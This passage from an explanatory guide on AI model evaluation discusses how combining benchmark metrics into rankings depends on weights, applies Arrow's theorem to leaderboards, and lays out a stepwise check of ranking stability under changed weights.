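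A model that fails a minimum requirement cannot make up for it with success elsewhere. Minimum requirements therefore suit legal duties and other cases where failure is unacceptable. Setting the minimum also involves a judgment about importance. If the bank lowered its minimum from 80% to 70%, B would be back in the running and would beat D on the equal average. A pass rate measured on a few cases may also fall below the minimum by chance, so the tester should check the margin of error before rejecting a model.

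### What Arrow's theorem implies

One way to avoid choosing weights might be to rank the models on each functionality and then combine the rankings, as in an election. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every such method has a limit. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating each metric as a voter. With at least three models and two metrics, no method can meet all of these conditions:

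- It always produces a complete ranking that doesn't contradict itself.
- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every metric ranks A above B, the combined ranking does too.
- No single metric always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the metrics order those two models.

Suppose a tester compares models on accuracy, speed and brevity, and ranks one above another if it does better on at least two of the three. On a set of logic questions, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was more accurate and faster than GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. Each model beats one of the others and loses to the other, so there is no winner. The researchers found cycles like this in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

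Averaging the models' ranks avoids circles but breaks the last condition. On history questions, adding the weaker model Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's. The researchers found such reversals in 44 subjects. Mean win rate, which Gordienko and colleagues found harder to game than an arithmetic mean, produces the same rankings as averaging ranks, so it has the same weakness.

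*Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) explains that the theorem guarantees only that each method has some set of rankings that causes a problem. It doesn't imply that every benchmark ranking is arbitrary, because real metrics often follow patterns that prevent the problem. For example, the models may fit in a line such that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the farther they are from it on either side. Majority comparisons then never form a cycle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues found that this pattern held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, or 41%.

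The theorem also covers only methods that use rankings alone. A weighted average of pass rates also uses the size of each difference. It never produces a circular ranking, and adding a new model can't change the order of two existing ones. But the tester has to choose the weights, which set how many points on one functionality make up for a point lost on another.

Using rankings instead still requires that kind of judgment. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers eight methods for combining results according to users' preferences, and someone has to choose one.

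### Rankings that survive a change of weights

Supporters of aggregate scores can argue that a score is sound for a stated use if they can justify the weights and if reasonable changes to the weights don't change the ranking. They don't have to show that their weights are the only correct ones.

Some rankings change little when the weights change. *StoreBench* (2026) has AI agents run an online store and weights business results at 0.7, reliability at 0.2 and continuity at 0.1. When the weights for business results and reliability were changed to 0.5 and 0.4, only Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol swapped places.

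The published averages imply reliability scores of about 0.85, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.81 for the top four models, in the same order as their business results. This explains why the four kept their order, since no positive weights can reverse the order of two models when one beats the other on every component. The averages also imply that all the models scored close to 1 on continuity, so that component has almost no effect on the ranking despite its weight of 0.1.

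Other rankings are only partly stable. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how far models adjust their style to a prompt, found the same four models at the top under every scoring rule it tried. The order of the top three changed with the weights, and their margins of error overlapped heavily. The results therefore support identifying a leading group, but not a single best model.

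First place is especially sensitive to the weights when thousands of models have similar scores. *BenchScope* (2026) drew random weights for six benchmarks and recalculated the leaderboard. The leader changed 12% of the time when the weights were nearly equal and 63% of the time when they varied widely. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 models on the mathematics benchmark.

Changing what goes into an average can matter more than changing the weights. When *BenchScope* removed one benchmark that largely duplicated another, the leader fell to fourth. In *AcuityBench*, leaving out one source of cases moved GPT-5-mini from third to eighth. *CogArena* (2026), which tests agents on psychology experiments, produced the same ranking under four sets of weights, but second through fourth place depended on whether the average included sessions in which some behaviors couldn't be measured.

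A component's scale can also act as a weight. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a competition with 11 teams in which one part of the score was so small compared with the others that it hardly counted. Making it larger reordered the teams. The average Kendall's tau between the official ranking and the alternatives was 0.61. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so on average about a fifth of the pairs switched places. The paper recommends putting all components on the same scale before adding them.

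### How to check the weights

A tester can run this check on saved results, usually without running any model again:

1. State what the score is for, and choose the weights and any cutoff before seeing the results. Write down the reason for each weight.
2. Set a range for each weight that informed people could defend. For example, a major translation error might count between two and ten times as much as a minor one.
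3. Recalculate the ranking across these ranges. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment banking tasks, replaced its weights of 1, 3, 5 and 10 with several other scales, including their squares. It also tripled the weight of each category in turn, and the ranking stayed fairly stable.
4. Leave out one component at a time and try another way of averaging. *FinTrace* (2026) did this with nine measures of how well 13 models handle financial tasks. Dropping any one of five measures left the ranking unchanged, and using the median instead of the mean switched only one of the 78 pairs.
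5. For models that compete for first place, calculate the weight at which they tie, as in the ACES example. If that weight lies outside the defensible range, the order is safe from that change.
6. Resample the test cases by template and repeat the calculation, so that the check covers chance as well as weights.
7. Report which comparisons hold throughout. If first place changes hands within the range, report the models as tied for that use and show the separate pass rates.

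The range of weights a tester tries needs as much justification as the weights themselves, because a tester can make any ranking look stable by changing the weights only slightly. The range can also be too wide, and a reversal under weights that nobody would defend is no reason to reject a score.

The check also can't correct for missing tests, because an untested functionality has a weight of zero in every version. Model C is the best of the four at recognizing fraud, but it has the lowest pass rate on the other two functionalities. If the bank's suite had no fraud reports, model C would rank last under any weights.
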